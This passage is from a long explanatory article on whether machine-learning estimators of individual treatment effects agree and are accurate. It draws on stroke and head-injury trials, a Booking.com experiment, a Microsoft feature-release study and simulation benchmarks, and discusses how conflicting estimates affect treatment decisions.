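| GANITE (neural network) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 | −0.65 | −1.87 |

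On the test data, the c-for-benefit was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all 17 methods. The calibration measure was positive for only two, the X-learner with BART and the causal forest. A calibration score of −5.86 means that the predictions were nearly seven times as far from the observed group effects as the trial's overall effect was. Yet even simple models predicted the outcomes themselves accurately. The results were similar in the other trial and when methods trained on one trial were tested on the other.

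### What the stroke results can show

A perfect model could not have scored much above 0.5 on the c-for-benefit. About 62% of the untreated patients had died or become dependent by six months, and aspirin lowered that by about 1.3 points. If the benefit were 2.6 points for half the patients and zero for the rest, and a perfect model sorted them correctly, 25.2% of pairs in the first half would show a benefit and 22.6% a harm, because patients' outcomes vary. In the other half, both figures would be 23.6%. The pairs in the two halves would look so alike that the model would score about 0.51.

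Even for a stronger treatment, such as a drug that halved the risk from 60% to 30% for half of the patients and did nothing for the rest, a perfect model would score only about 0.59. A score near 1 is possible only if the recorded characteristics almost completely determine what would happen to each patient with and without treatment. The random forests' score of 0.97 in training is therefore a sign that they had memorised outcomes.

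The test set contained about 3,000 pairs, so the score's standard error was roughly 0.009. The scores of a useless model and the perfect one in the example would differ by about one standard error. Xia, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023) show in *Methodological concerns about "concordance-statistic for benefit" as a measure of discrimination* that the score is not a proper scoring rule, so the true effects are not guaranteed the best expected score. According to *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, it isn't clear what quantity the score estimates, and matching patients on their characteristics instead of their predicted effects can change the result.

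Noise also limits how high a model can score on the calibration measure. When the test set is split into five groups, each group has about 610 patients per arm, so its observed effect has a standard error of nearly 3 points, more than twice the average benefit. In the example with benefits of 2.6 and zero, even a perfect model would score about zero, because almost all the variation between groups would be noise.

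The scores do contain evidence against most of the models. If the T-learner with logistic regression were right, its c-for-benefit should be near its mbcb of 0.55, but it was 0.50, about five standard errors lower. Strongly negative calibration scores are also evidence against a model, since noise alone would leave a good model's score near zero. Most of the methods predicted much more variation in aspirin's effect than the test data supported. The causal forest and the Bayesian causal forest were among the best on calibration. Their scores were low in training too, so they had fitted little variation that could fail to recur in the test data.

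Chen and colleagues measured whether each method's estimates replicate, not whether the methods agree with one another. These results can differ, because an estimator that gave every patient the same effect would replicate well without distinguishing between patients, and several methods could agree because they fit the same noise. The evidence of disagreement on this trial comes from Bouvier and colleagues, who also found no significant variation in aspirin's effect. Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that aspirin works differently in men and women, but they accept that spurious variation could explain their results.

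In simulated trials where logistic models had the right form, the methods based on them did estimate the effects accurately, while the causal forest and the T-learner with random forests did poorly. The plots showed a discrepancy between training and test data only for the methods that did poorly, which supports using such plots as a check. Chen and colleagues warn against "blindly applying" these methods to patients, but they also think that better patient data might improve them. In practice, they worry about undertreatment. If aspirin lowers everyone's risk of death or dependency by 1.3 percentage points, withholding it from 1,000 patients whom a model predicts it will harm would leave about 13 more of them dead or dependent.

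Replacing individual predictions with group averages wouldn't have solved the problem in this trial. The test set would need about 110,000 patients to bring the standard error in each fifth down to 0.65 points, half of the average benefit. Sechidis, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* that sponsors usually design trials to show an overall effect, so the trials are often too small for firm statements about subgroups.

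An analyst can still predict different benefits for different patients while estimating only one number for the treatment. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (Hoogland, IntHout and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which the treatment changes everyone's odds by the same factor. One such treatment lowers a risk of 50% to 27%, a gain of 23 percentage points, and a risk of 27% to 12%, a gain of 15. For aspirin, a factor of about 0.95 would reproduce the average benefit and imply a gain of 1.4 points for a patient with a 50% risk, 0.3 points for one with a 95% risk, and no harm for anyone. A trial can estimate this factor fairly well, but the model would be wrong if the factor varied between patients.

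### Groups that depend on the estimator

Sorting people by predicted effect makes the groups depend on the estimator used. In their online appendix, Chernozhukov and colleagues define ideal groups, sorted by true effect, in which average effects must rise from one group to the next. Nobody can form those groups, and the fifth of people with the highest predicted effects may not have the highest average effect. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) therefore provides estimates and standard errors that don't assume average effects rise from group to group.

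Sorting patients poorly can hide real differences in the effect. Suppose the drug raises recovery by 4 points in group A and does nothing in group B, but the estimator sorts patients by a characteristic unrelated to their group. Each fifth of the patients would then contain both groups equally and show an effect of 2 points. The effect could still differ between patients, because the test only shows that it doesn't vary with this estimator's predictions.

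Two estimators can also sort people differently and both pass the test. In the earlier table of ten patients, person 3 is in Q's top fifth and P's second fifth. With enough similar patients, a trial could measure the average effect in each group accurately, and the averages could differ. Both would be correct, but the doctor would still have to choose which one to use for person 3, which is the reference class problem again. Likewise, in the Indian results, the two models' top fifths gained similar amounts, but this doesn't show that they contain the same villages.

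Alam, Kundu and Linero (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning*, prefer coarse subgroups for practical reasons. On one data set, they found that reasonable methods estimated very different amounts of variation in the treatment effect. They search for subgroups with a shallow decision tree so that a doctor can read the result. They find that the obvious search rule oddly favours subgroups with uncertain effects, because it maximises the expected squared difference between a subgroup's effect and the average effect. That expected value is the square of the estimated difference plus the variance of the estimate.

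A subgroup whose effect is 1 point above average, with a standard error of 0.2, scores 1.04 (1² + 0.2²). A subgroup whose effect is 0.5 points above average, with a standard error of 2, scores 4.25 (0.5² + 2²), although a follow-up study would be much less likely to confirm that difference. Alam and colleagues add a penalty for the errors that such a study would reveal. At one setting of the penalty, the variance drops out of the score, and at higher settings it lowers a subgroup's score.

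### When averaged predictions miss the group effect

Companies and health agencies often train a model to predict individual treatment effects, then average its predictions over groups such as countries or age bands. Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, show that these averages can be wrong even when the data come from a randomised experiment. They define group bias as the average prediction in a group minus the group's true average effect, which the experiment can estimate directly.

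When effects are differences, the average of the true CATE over a group equals the group average effect, so any group bias comes from estimation error. As with estimators 1 and 2, errors can cancel over the whole population but not within a group, and shrinkage tends to pull a small group's estimate toward the rest. In a simulation with 250 people in two groups, Persson and colleagues found biased group averages from a causal forest and from S-, T-, X- and DR-learners, although every model was given group membership. The direction of the bias varied between methods, so averaging individual predictions doesn't reliably remove disagreement between estimators. In a sample this small, though, much of the bias may be noise, and a consistent estimator's group bias would disappear as the data grew.

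The average of individual ratios can also differ from the group's ratio. Suppose half of a group has a 10% chance of booking a hotel and an offer leaves it unchanged, while the other half has a 40% chance, which the offer raises to 60%. The ratios of the chance with the offer to the chance without it are 1 and 1.5, which average 1.25. But the offer raises the group's booking rate from 25% to 35%, a ratio of 1.4. The correct average weights each person's ratio by their chance of booking without the offer, divided by the group's booking rate without it. The weights here are 0.4 and 1.6, which gives 1.4. The simple average is below the true ratio in this example, although Persson and colleagues state that this can never happen.

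One test involved a model that the travel site Booking.com used to predict how much a free benefit would raise users' chances of completing a booking. In the experiment, 18.5 million user sessions were assigned to the offer and the same number to no offer. Users were grouped by country of origin. Estimated bias in the smallest countries ranged from about −2 to more than +4 standard deviations of the countries' measured effects. In the five largest countries, which made up over three-quarters of the sessions, it stayed within 1 standard deviation of zero.

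Persson and colleagues attribute this pattern to shrinkage toward the global average, which fits the narrow range of the predicted country effects. Noise may also contribute, because the measured effects in small countries would range more widely than the predictions even if the model were perfect. The time between experiments may matter too, since the model came from an experiment a year earlier and this one ran from January to March 2020, as the pandemic began to disrupt travel.

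Subtracting each country's full estimated bias from its predictions overcorrects small countries whose bias estimates are mostly noise. Persson and colleagues subtract only a fraction of the estimate, b²/(b² + σ²), where b is the true bias and σ is the standard error of its estimate. When b and σ are equal, they subtract half of the estimated bias. The analyst has to estimate both from the data. On held-out sessions, every version of the correction cut the largest positive bias from more than 4 standard deviations to just over 1, but the full correction made the largest negative bias worse by almost 1 standard deviation.

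The correction shifts every prediction in a country by the same amount, so two estimators could have the same average for a country and still rank its users in opposite orders.

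## Whether agreement shows accuracy, and whether more data brings it

The four views depend on two factual questions. The first is whether agreement between estimators is evidence that they are right, as Künzel and colleagues assume when they advise acting on an estimate that many methods share. The second is whether larger data sets and better models will remove disagreement. If so, a hospital with conflicting predictions can wait and collect more records; otherwise, it needs another way to decide.

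### What agreement can show

If two estimators of the same CATE disagree by D, at least one of them has an error of D/2 or more. Agreement doesn't show that either is accurate, because the relevant half of the earlier bound, |r₁ − r₂| ≤ D, limits only the difference between their effect errors. If D is 0.1, the errors could both be 0.05, or they could be 3 and 3.1.

An analyst who knew ρ, which measures how similar the two estimators' errors are, could learn more from D. If both estimators have the same error r, the earlier formula D = r√(2(1 − ρ)) rearranges to r = D/√(2(1 − ρ)). The table gives each estimator's error when the two disagree by 1 point.

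| ρ | Errors | Error of each estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unrelated | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | partly shared | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | very similar | 2.24 |
| 0.99 | almost identical | 7.07 |

A disagreement of 1 point is reassuring if the estimators' errors are unrelated, but it is almost no evidence of accuracy if the errors are nearly identical. An analyst can calculate the disagreement D from real data but not the correlation ρ between the errors, so the value of agreement depends on an assumption about how the errors are correlated.

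García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026), in *Identification multiplicity across study designs*, make the same point about any number of analyses. If all the analyses have the same bias, subtracting one result from another cancels it, so comparing the results can't detect it, however large the sample.

### Errors that estimators share

Estimators share an error when the same confounder is missing from the data they all use. In the earlier hospital example, where nobody recorded frailty, the difference between treated and untreated patients was 5 points, but the true effect was 2. S-, T-, X-, R- and DR-learners all assume that there is no unmeasured confounding, so with enough records they would all predict about 5. García Meixide and Ríos Insua advise against counting such results as separate confirmations. Regression and propensity weighting with the same characteristics estimate the same quantity,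 so both are wrong if that quantity is not the causal effect.

Estimators can also agree because they share a faulty nuisance model. Suppose the true effect for some type of person is 2, only 5% of these people get the treatment, and the model of untreated outcomes predicts 3 points too high. The T-learner subtracts that prediction and gets −1. The X-learner puts 95% of its weight on the effects imputed for treated people, which come from the same faulty model, and gets −0.85. The two estimates differ by only 0.15, and both predict harm from a treatment that helps. A DR-learner with the right propensity scores would predict 2, so adding it to the comparison would expose the problem.

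Methods from one family also share defaults, which is one reason the correlations among Bayesian tree methods in the Ghana trial were above 0.95.

Randomisation removes confounding, but estimators trained on the same trial are still affected by the same chance imbalances. If the treated men in a trial happen to be healthier than the untreated men, every flexible method will tend to predict that the treatment helps men more.

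Miratrix, Polskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials*, analysed 1,254 students from a trial of Career Academies, an American high-school programme, with four methods: an S-learner built on BART, a causal forest, an R-learner and a DR-learner. All four predicted larger gains in later earnings for men than for women. Miratrix and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of model. But a plain comparison of the same records already gives a gain of $230 a month for men and $73 for women, so all four methods were fitting the same difference. If part of that difference was due to chance, all four would have reproduced it, and only new data could test for that.

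Agreement is stronger evidence of accuracy when the estimators would fail for different reasons. García Meixide and Ríos Insua suggest writing down which assumptions each analysis shares with the others, because methods with different names can still fail for the same reason. Disagreement can also be informative. If an analyst has good grounds to think that one method errs upward and another downward, the truth lies between their results, apart from sampling error. The average of the two wouldn't bound the truth on both sides, and neither would ten methods that all err upward.

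### Agreement on a wrong answer at Microsoft

The product-release study provides a rare check because it has both an experiment and ordinary records for the same treatment. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random 2.6% of 435,170 devices. Over the same two weeks, the researchers collected records on 445,286 similar devices whose owners could turn the feature on themselves, and 4.5% had done so. These owners were heavier users, with about 69% of their devices in the "highly engaged" category, compared with 45% of the others.

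The researchers used the ordinary records to estimate the average effect on two outcomes, a general measure of device performance and the specific outcome that the feature targeted. They used five methods: linear regression, separate outcome models, propensity weighting, matching, and a doubly robust method that averages scores like the DR-learner's.

The five results for general performance were close to each other and to the truth. The doubly robust estimate was 0.206 and the experiment gave 0.210, while a plain comparison of treated and untreated devices gave 0.552. The five results for the targeted outcome were also close to each other, but they were wrong. The best methods estimated that the feature lowered the probability of the outcome by 54 percentage points, while the experiment showed a fall of 43. The adjusted estimates barely differed from the plain comparison. An analyst without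 the experiment would have seen similar agreement in both cases.

*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* gives a missing confounder as the likely explanation. The recorded characteristics predicted the targeted outcome among treated devices little better than guessing, so adjusting for them could hardly change the estimate. This poor prediction was some warning that the records lacked something important.

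A common sensitivity check made the wrong estimate look robust and the right one look fragile. The check calculates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to reduce the estimated effect to zero. Under the researchers' assumptions, the confounder would have to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome for the targeted outcome, where the estimate was wrong, but only 1.3% for general performance, where it was right. The check measures how far an estimate is from zero relative to the possible bias, and an effect can be certainly negative while its estimate is still 11 points too large.

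The estimates for groups of devices had the same problem. The researchers combined several metalearners, used a small decision tree to divide the experimental devices into groups, and compared each group's average predicted effect in the two samples.

| Group of devices | Experiment | Ordinary records | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most affected | −0.460 | −0.561 | 0.101 |
| Least affected | −0.226 | −0.414 | 0.188 |
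| Difference between the two | 0.234 | 0.147 | |

Estimates from the ordinary records put the groups in the right order but overstated the effect in all of them. The overstatement was nearly twice as large in the least affected group, so the estimates also understated how much the effect varied. Subtracting the 11-point average error from every prediction would almost correct the most affected group, but would leave the least affected one at about −0.30, compared with −0.226 in the experiment. The experiment's group figures are also averages of model predictions, so part of the gap may come from the models rather than from confounding.

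This is evidence that estimators' agreement about who benefits more can be trustworthy even when their agreement about how much people benefit isn't. But it comes from one product and one outcome, and a confounder that biases the estimates for some groups more than others can reverse the groups' ranking.

### When more data must bring agreement

An estimator is consistent if its effect error shrinks to zero as the number of records grows. This is different from the consistency assumption about recorded outcomes. If two estimators are consistent for the same CATE, r₁ and r₂ both approach zero. The disagreement D can't exceed their sum, so it approaches zero too.

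That argument fails if the estimators adjust for different variables and only one set is sufficient. Suppose one analyst at the hospital has a frailty score for every patient and another doesn't. The first uses frailty in the nuisance models of a DR-learner, then regresses the doubly robust scores on age alone, so both analysts are estimating the CATE given age. The first analyst's estimate approaches 2 and the second's approaches 5. With 1,000 patients of one age group, half of them treated, each estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.6, small enough to reveal the gap of 3 points. With 100,000 patients, the standard error falls to about 0.06, but the gap is still 3.

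If the analysts know that one of the two adjustments is right but not which one, García Meixide and Ríos Insua recommend reporting a range that covers both intervals. This range has the stated coverage, but it is always at least 3 points wide, because the two answers are 3 points apart.

The argument also fails if the estimators have different targets. Vegetabile's two correct CATEs for the same person, +5 and −1, would stay six points apart in an infinite sample because they condition on different characteristics. Targets can also differ between populations. If the 74-year-olds at one hospital are healthier than those at another in ways that nobody recorded, the CATE given age can differ between the hospitals, and both estimates can be right.

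Analysts sometimes change the population they are studying without intending to. In the product-release study, the researchers dropped devices that were too unlikely to adopt the feature for a fair comparison, which removed 32% of the ordinary records. The average effect over the remaining devices can differ from the average over all devices. García Meixide and Ríos Insua distinguish this kind of difference from a violated assumption, because two analyses with different targets can disagree without either being wrong.

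Finally, an estimator may not be consistent. With more data, a straight line fitted to a curved effect approaches the best straight line, but the remaining error never goes away. Heavy penalties have a similar result, as in the earlier example where, with unlimited data, the DR-learner estimated an effect of 2 and the R-learner 3.4.

### How quickly disagreement shrinks

Theory therefore promises agreement only under conditions that a randomised trial and flexible estimators can meet, and it doesn't promise it soon.

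The retraining experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests that data from a million people may not be enough, since at that size many estimators' predictions for a person still depended on which arm that person had been assigned to. Fu and colleagues call the share of people whose predictions differed between arms by a statistically significant amount the discrepancy ratio.

The discrepancy ratio compares an estimator with itself, so it isn't direct evidence about disagreement between two different methods. It also counts significant differences without measuring their size. More data reduces both the random variation among runs and the gap between runs in which a person was treated and runs in which they weren't, so a test can keep detecting the gap after it has become too small to matter. Even if an estimator had no such gap, about 5% of people would show a significant difference by chance.

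Fu and colleagues go too far in arguing that the error behind the inconsistency comes from the targets each method learns from, so better training can't remove it. The DR-learner learns from scores that scatter widely around the true effect, but its final regression averages them over many people. In the paper's formula, the terms cancel if the final prediction equals the true effect, however much the targets vary.

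Their remedy in fact reduces the error through extra smoothing. They predict each person's effect with models trained on other people, then fit a new model to those predictions. This lowered the squared error of effect estimates from five metalearners by an average of 7.8% on the ACIC2016 benchmark and 46.3% on ACIC2018. The R-learner improved most on both, while the X-learner did not improve on ACIC2016. Some of the inconsistency can therefore be avoided without collecting more data.

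Miratrix and colleagues measured more directly how accuracy improves with sample size. They used two American education trials, Career Academies and a college programme called ASAP, to build artificial populations of 100,000 people with realistic characteristics. To avoid favouring one kind of method, they took the "true" effects from nine different models in turn. They then drew trials of 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 people, half of them treated, and ran 18 methods with mostly default settings.

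The table shows the average effect error for some of these methods. The errors are averaged over continuous and yes-or-no outcomes, which have different scales, so they are useful mainly for comparing methods. The last column applies the reported percentage changes to the first column.

| Method | 1,000 people | Change with 5,000 | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-learner, BART | 0.13 | −29% | 0.09 |
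| Causal forest | 0.14 | −21% | 0.11 |
| R-learner, lasso | 0.15 | −28% | 0.11 |
| Average effect for everyone | 0.16 | −4% | 0.15 |
| T-learner, random forests | 0.17 | −13% | 0.15 |
| T-learner, BART | 0.21 | −29% | 0.15 |
| S-learner, linear regression | 0.23 | −45% | 0.13 |
| Normalised DR-learner | 0.27 | −53% | 0.13 |

More data did bring the methods closer in accuracy. With 1,000 people, the last four methods were worse than predicting the average effect for everyone, and with 5,000 they matched it or did slightly better. But accuracy improved slowly. Across all methods, the error fell by 13% with twice as many people and by 28% with five times as many. Both figures imply that the error shrinks roughly as N^(−0.2), where N is the number of people. If that trend continued, halving the error would take roughly 30 times as many people, compared with four times as many for a group average.

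Under the bound on D, the two best methods, the BART S-learner and the causal forest, could disagree by up to about 0.27 with 1,000 people and about 0.20 with 5,000. Even the lower limit is more than the true effects vary, which is about 0.15. Miratrix and colleagues don't report how much the methods actually disagreed.

With 5,000 people, the random part of the error fell by 39% and the systematic part by only 21%. The systematic part comes from each method's defaults, such as what it shrinks toward, so as trials grow, more of the disagreement will come from those defaults and less from chance.

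Adding covariates can cancel the benefit of a larger sample. When Miratrix and colleagues added characteristics that had no influence on the effect, the average error rose by 15%, about as much as it had fallen when the sample doubled. The T-learner with random forests did best, with a 14% fall in error, while the error of a linear regression with every pairwise interaction more than doubled. A hospital that links more databases to its trial records gets a more detailed CATE, but estimates of it may also differ more.

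Even the best method ranked people only moderately well. Its predicted effects had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the true effects, and about 60% of the people it placed in the top fifth belonged there. Miratrix and colleagues think this may be good enough for setting broad priorities but not for high-stakes decisions about individuals. These figures come from a favourable setting in which the recorded characteristics explained all the variation in the effect.

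### Whether better models would settle it

Better prediction models reduce disagreement caused by poor nuisance models. The product-release researchers kept the doubly robust method fixed and changed only the nuisance models inside it. As these models predicted better, the estimate for general performance moved almost steadily closer to the experiment's 0.21. The worst-fitting models did no better than the plain comparison, and a random forest with default settings produced an estimate of −55 because its propensity scores were unstable. Careful tuning made no comparable difference for the targeted outcome, where the problem was a missing variable.

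A better prediction model doesn't settle which metalearner to use, though. In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) built S-, X- and DR-learners on the same strong base learner, TabPFN-v3.5. TabPFN-v3.5 is a neural network trained in advance on many artificial tables, so it can predict on a new table without further training.

They also tested three pretrained causal models, which apply the same idea to treatment effects. To build one of these, *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) generated millions of artificial worlds, each with its own causal structure. For each world, they simulated ordinary records and the outcomes if someone imposed the treatment, and they trained a network to predict those outcomes from the records. An analyst then gives the network a whole data set and receives predicted outcomes with and without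 treatment.

Jung and colleagues used three data sets with simulated effects, ACIC2016 and two versions of a study of job training and earnings. They also used data from three real randomised trials, one of HIV drugs and two of bonuses for unemployed people who found work. For the trials, the outcome was something measured before the treatment, such as earlier earnings, so the true effect is zero for everyone. The table gives the mean squared effect error over 40 repetitions, in millions for the job training data.

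| Method | ACIC2016 | Job training, version 1 | Job training, version 2 | HIV trial | Pennsylvania bonus | Illinois bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-learner, TabPFN | 1.25 | 415 | 75 | 0.0008 | 0.0015 | 0.0062 |
| X-learner, TabPFN | 1.11 | 456 | 145 | 0.0232 | 0.0237 | 0.0213 |
| DR-learner, TabPFN | 1.17 | 43 | 15 | 0.0159 | 0.0247 | 0.0153 |
| CausalPFN | 3.24 | 44 | 11 | 0.0146 | 0.0166 | 0.0051 |
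| Do-PFN | 31.5 | 373 | 81 | 0.0203 | 0.0177 | 0.1249 |
| CausalFM | 23.6 | 423 | 86 | 0.0053 | 0.0023 | 0.0016 |

With the base learner fixed, the best metalearner was the X-learner on ACIC2016, the DR-learner on both job-training data sets and the S-learner on all three trials. The X-learner's lead is small compared with the variation between repetitions and may be noise. The other two results are clear, and the methods' default behavior probably explains them. The S-learner shrinks its estimates toward zero, which is ideal on the trials because the true effect there is zero. A method that ignored the data and always predicted zero would get a perfect score on them. In the job-training study, the treated and untreated people were very different, and the DR-learner's propensity scores help correct for that.

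On the job-training data, the typical error in predicted earnings in the first version was about $6,500 for the DR-learner and more than $20,000 for the other two metalearners, although all three used the same base learner and records. An analyst with real data wouldn't know which column of the table the data resembled, which is also why no one can use Yu and Sun's benchmark to choose one estimator for every use.

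The pretrained models' accuracy also depended on the data set, and no method did best on every one. CausalPFN had the lowest error of any method on the second job-training data set. CausalFM had the lowest on the Illinois trial but did badly on ACIC2016.

Jung and colleagues ran further tests that suggest pretrained models have built-in defaults. When they reversed the direction of the confounding in artificial data without changing anyone's true effect, CausalPFN's predictions changed noticeably. When they doubled every true effect, Do-PFN's predictions did not adjust well. Metalearners and similar methods built on TabPFN generally had smaller errors on both tests.

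In the same simulations, the methods also received different information about the same people. One version of the records included the confounder itself, another a variable through which the whole effect operated, a third a random nudge toward treatment, and a fourth two imperfect measurements of the confounder. Each version was enough to identify the same CATE, so consistent methods would agree given enough records. In these samples, however, the most accurate method depended on the version. When the confounder was hidden and nothing replaced it, most models' errors rose sharply.

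Training on millions of artificial worlds can't supply information that the analyst's records lack. Robertson and colleagues prove that their training makes Do-PFN as accurate as possible on average over its training worlds, but caution that this doesn't mean the model can estimate every causal effect. If the records are compatible with several effects, the prediction depends on which worlds were common in training. Two pretrained models with different training worlds could then disagree about a patient no matter how many records the hospital collected.

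## When disagreement changes who is treated

A doctor still has to decide whom to treat when estimators disagree. A treatment is worth giving when its benefit outweighs its burdens, which may be money, side effects or a nurse's time. The effect that would just offset those burdens is the threshold for treating. Disagreement changes a decision only when some estimates lie above the threshold and others below it.

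Suppose the threshold is 1 point on the recovery scale, and three estimators give predictions for three types of patient.

| Estimates | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2, 5 and 12 | treat, whichever estimator the doctor uses |
| −8, −3 and 0 | don't treat, whichever estimator the doctor uses |
| 0.8, 0.9 and 1.3 | depends on the estimator |

The 10-point gap in the top row does not change the decision, but the half-point gap in the bottom row reverses it.

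The loss from a wrong decision is the distance between the true effect and the threshold. If the true effect in the bottom row is 1.1, withholding the treatment loses only 0.1 points. If the estimates are −6 and 9 and the true effect lies between them, treating could lose up to 7 points and withholding up to 8. A doctor who wants to limit the worst possible loss would therefore treat, and in general would treat whenever the midpoint of the estimates is above the threshold. This reasoning fails when all the estimators err in the same direction, as they did on Microsoft's targeted outcome.

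### Rules of equal value

The value of a treatment rule is the average outcome, net of treatment costs, if doctors followed it. In the population with groups A and B, the true effect is 2 for everyone, and treatment costs 1 per person. Estimator 1 predicts an effect of 4 in A and 0 in B, so its rule treats only A. Estimator 2's rule treats only B. The table shows what each rule gains compared with treating nobody.

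| Rule | Gain per person in A | Gain per person in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Estimator 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Treat everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two estimators' rules have the same value but treat entirely different people. Treating everyone has twice the value of either rule and requires no estimator.

A randomised trial can measure a rule's value without measuring anyone's effect, because some patients happen to get the treatment the rule would have given them. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, use the standard formula for the average outcome under a rule π, which equals 1 for people it treats and 0 for the rest:

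E[π(X)·(W/e)·Y + (1 − π(X))·((1 − W)/(1 − e))·Y]

Patients whose actual treatment differs from the one the rule recommends contribute zero to the estimate of the rule's value. The other patients get more weight the less likely they were to receive their treatment. In the example, if the outcome has a standard deviation of 10 and each patient has a 50% chance of treatment, a trial needs about 3,200 people before the 0.5-point advantage of treating everyone over following estimator 1's rule reaches two standard errors. No trial of any size could show that one estimator's rule is better than the other's.

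Real treatment rules also often fail to beat treating everyone. Of the 22 rules that Bouvier and colleagues tested, 17 did no better than giving aspirin to every stroke patient, and 19 did no better than giving tranexamic acid to every patient with a head injury. These comparisons ignore costs. If each treatment cost the equivalent of 1 percentage point, the stroke rule that treated 11% of patients would beat the one that treated 90% by about 0.9 points, which is only one standard error.

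A-learning and the modified covariate method appear to be exceptions, but their results seem more likely to come from a flaw in the evaluation than from a real benefit. In the head injury trial, 85.9% of patients would have avoided death from their injury under their treatment rules, compared with 81.9% if everyone got the drug. These figures imply that the drug raised survival by 24 percentage points in the half of patients the rules would treat and lowered it by 21 points in the other half. Yet the study's own test found no significant variation in the drug's effect, and no other method came close to this result.

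Methods that search directly for a good rule, without estimating effects, can also disagree about whom to treat. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) compares its rules, which use people's education and previous earnings, with those from an earlier study by Kitagawa and Tetenov. The two methods drew different boundaries around the people to treat, even when limited to the same class of rules, because they estimate the value of a rule differently.

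### A fixed budget

When a hospital has too few places to treat everyone whose predicted effect is above the cost threshold, it treats the people with the highest predicted effects until the places run out. Only the ranking of the predictions matters in this case, so adding 10 to every prediction would not change who is treated.

The system that Wu and Yan deployed at LinkedIn assigns job postings to policy tiers by the rank of their estimated effects. Their experiment tested only two levels of free service, so they had to assume a linear relationship between service level and effect to estimate the effects of other levels. They used ranks because any increasing curve would give the same ranking.

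However, the ranking depends on the estimator. In Wu and Yan's study, the X- and R-learners' estimates for paid conversions had a rank correlation of 0.74. If the estimates were normally distributed, the two learners' top halves would overlap by about 77%. The causal forest's correlation with each learner was about 0.35, so its top half would overlap with either of theirs by about 61%. Random selection would give an overlap of 50%.

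Athey and colleagues measured the value of ranking students well, using a 2017 experiment with 25,167 community-college students in New York. Half of the students received texts and emails about renewing their applications for federal financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%, with no sign that they discouraged anyone. A college that could afford to remind everyone would therefore not need to choose between estimators. The table shows the share of the total gain a college would get by reminding only half of the students.

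| How the college chooses half of the students | Share of the total gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| At random | 50% |
| Highest effects according to a causal forest | 68% (60% to 77%) |
| Highest effects according to a simple logistic model | 75% (67% to 84%) |
| Least likely to apply without a reminder | less than a third |

In the simple model, as in the one Hoogland and colleagues describe, a reminder changes every student's odds of applying by the same factor, so students with middling chances gain most. This model did at least as well as the much more flexible causal forest. Choosing the students who seemed to need reminders most did worse than choosing at random, probably because a text message mainly helps people who are already close to applying.

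These results also limit how much the two better rules can disagree. If they chose entirely different students, their gains would add up to 143% of the total, which is impossible when nobody is harmed. The students both rules choose must therefore account for at least 43% of the total gain. Estimators 1 and 2 can choose entirely different people because each captures exactly half of the gain.

### Three scores for heart disease

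The best-known case of advice that changes with the model comes from risk prediction. Kent and Shah (2012) applied the Framingham, ARIC and Reynolds scores to a nationally representative population and found that, for at least 60% of potential patients, the advice about aspirin depended on the score used. This is the example that Chang and colleagues cite. The scores agreed more often about men than about women, so a woman's treatment was more likely to depend on her doctor's choice of score.

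These scores predict risk, not treatment effects, so a doctor needs a further assumption to estimate the benefit of aspirin from them. Kent's *Risk and treatment effect heterogeneity in trials* describes the risk of the outcome as a mathematical determinant of a treatment's absolute benefit. Suppose aspirin prevented a tenth of heart attacks at every level of risk. It would lower a risk of 20% by 2 percentage points and a risk of 5% by half a point. If its side effects were as bad as 1 extra heart attack per 100 people, the threshold for treating would be a risk of 10%. A woman with scores of 8%, 9% and 14% would then get conflicting advice, even if everyone agreed on the share of heart attacks aspirin prevents.

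The scores also differ in what they predict. According to *Women Up, Men Down*, the Framingham score predicts death or heart attack, while the Reynolds score has different endpoints and uses family history and a blood marker of inflammation. Two scores that predict different events can give the same patient different risks and both be right, much like Vegetabile's two correct CATEs for one person.

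The 60% figure describes the guidelines of its time. *Aspirin in Primary Prevention of CVD*, a recent review, bases the decision on net benefit, weighing a patient's risk of heart disease against their risk of bleeding. This is a better criterion, but it also requires predicting bleeding risk, which models can disagree about too.

### The patient who goes without

In a 2014 interview with NEJM Journal Watch, the cardiologist McEvoy argued that doctors can allocate therapies even when predictions for individuals are unreliable, because they make decisions for many patients and those decisions will be accurate on average. The interviewer replied that the patient's point of view matters too.

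The argument from averages has some merit. Suppose there is a third group, C, as large as A and B, in which the treatment lowers the outcome by 2 and still costs 1, and both estimators correctly predict this harm. On average, treating everyone loses a third of a point per person, treating nobody gains nothing, and following either estimator gains a third of a point. A hospital that refused to use either estimator because they conflict about A and B would do worse than one that picked between them at random.

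The average doesn't show which patients lose from that choice. Under estimator 1, each patient in group A gains 1 point, and each patient in group B misses the 1-point gain they would have had under estimator 2. If there is enough of the drug for both groups, group B can object that the hospital should have treated them too, since excluding them benefits nobody. If the hospital can treat only a third of the population, some patients must go without, and group B's objection is to how the hospital chose whom to treat.

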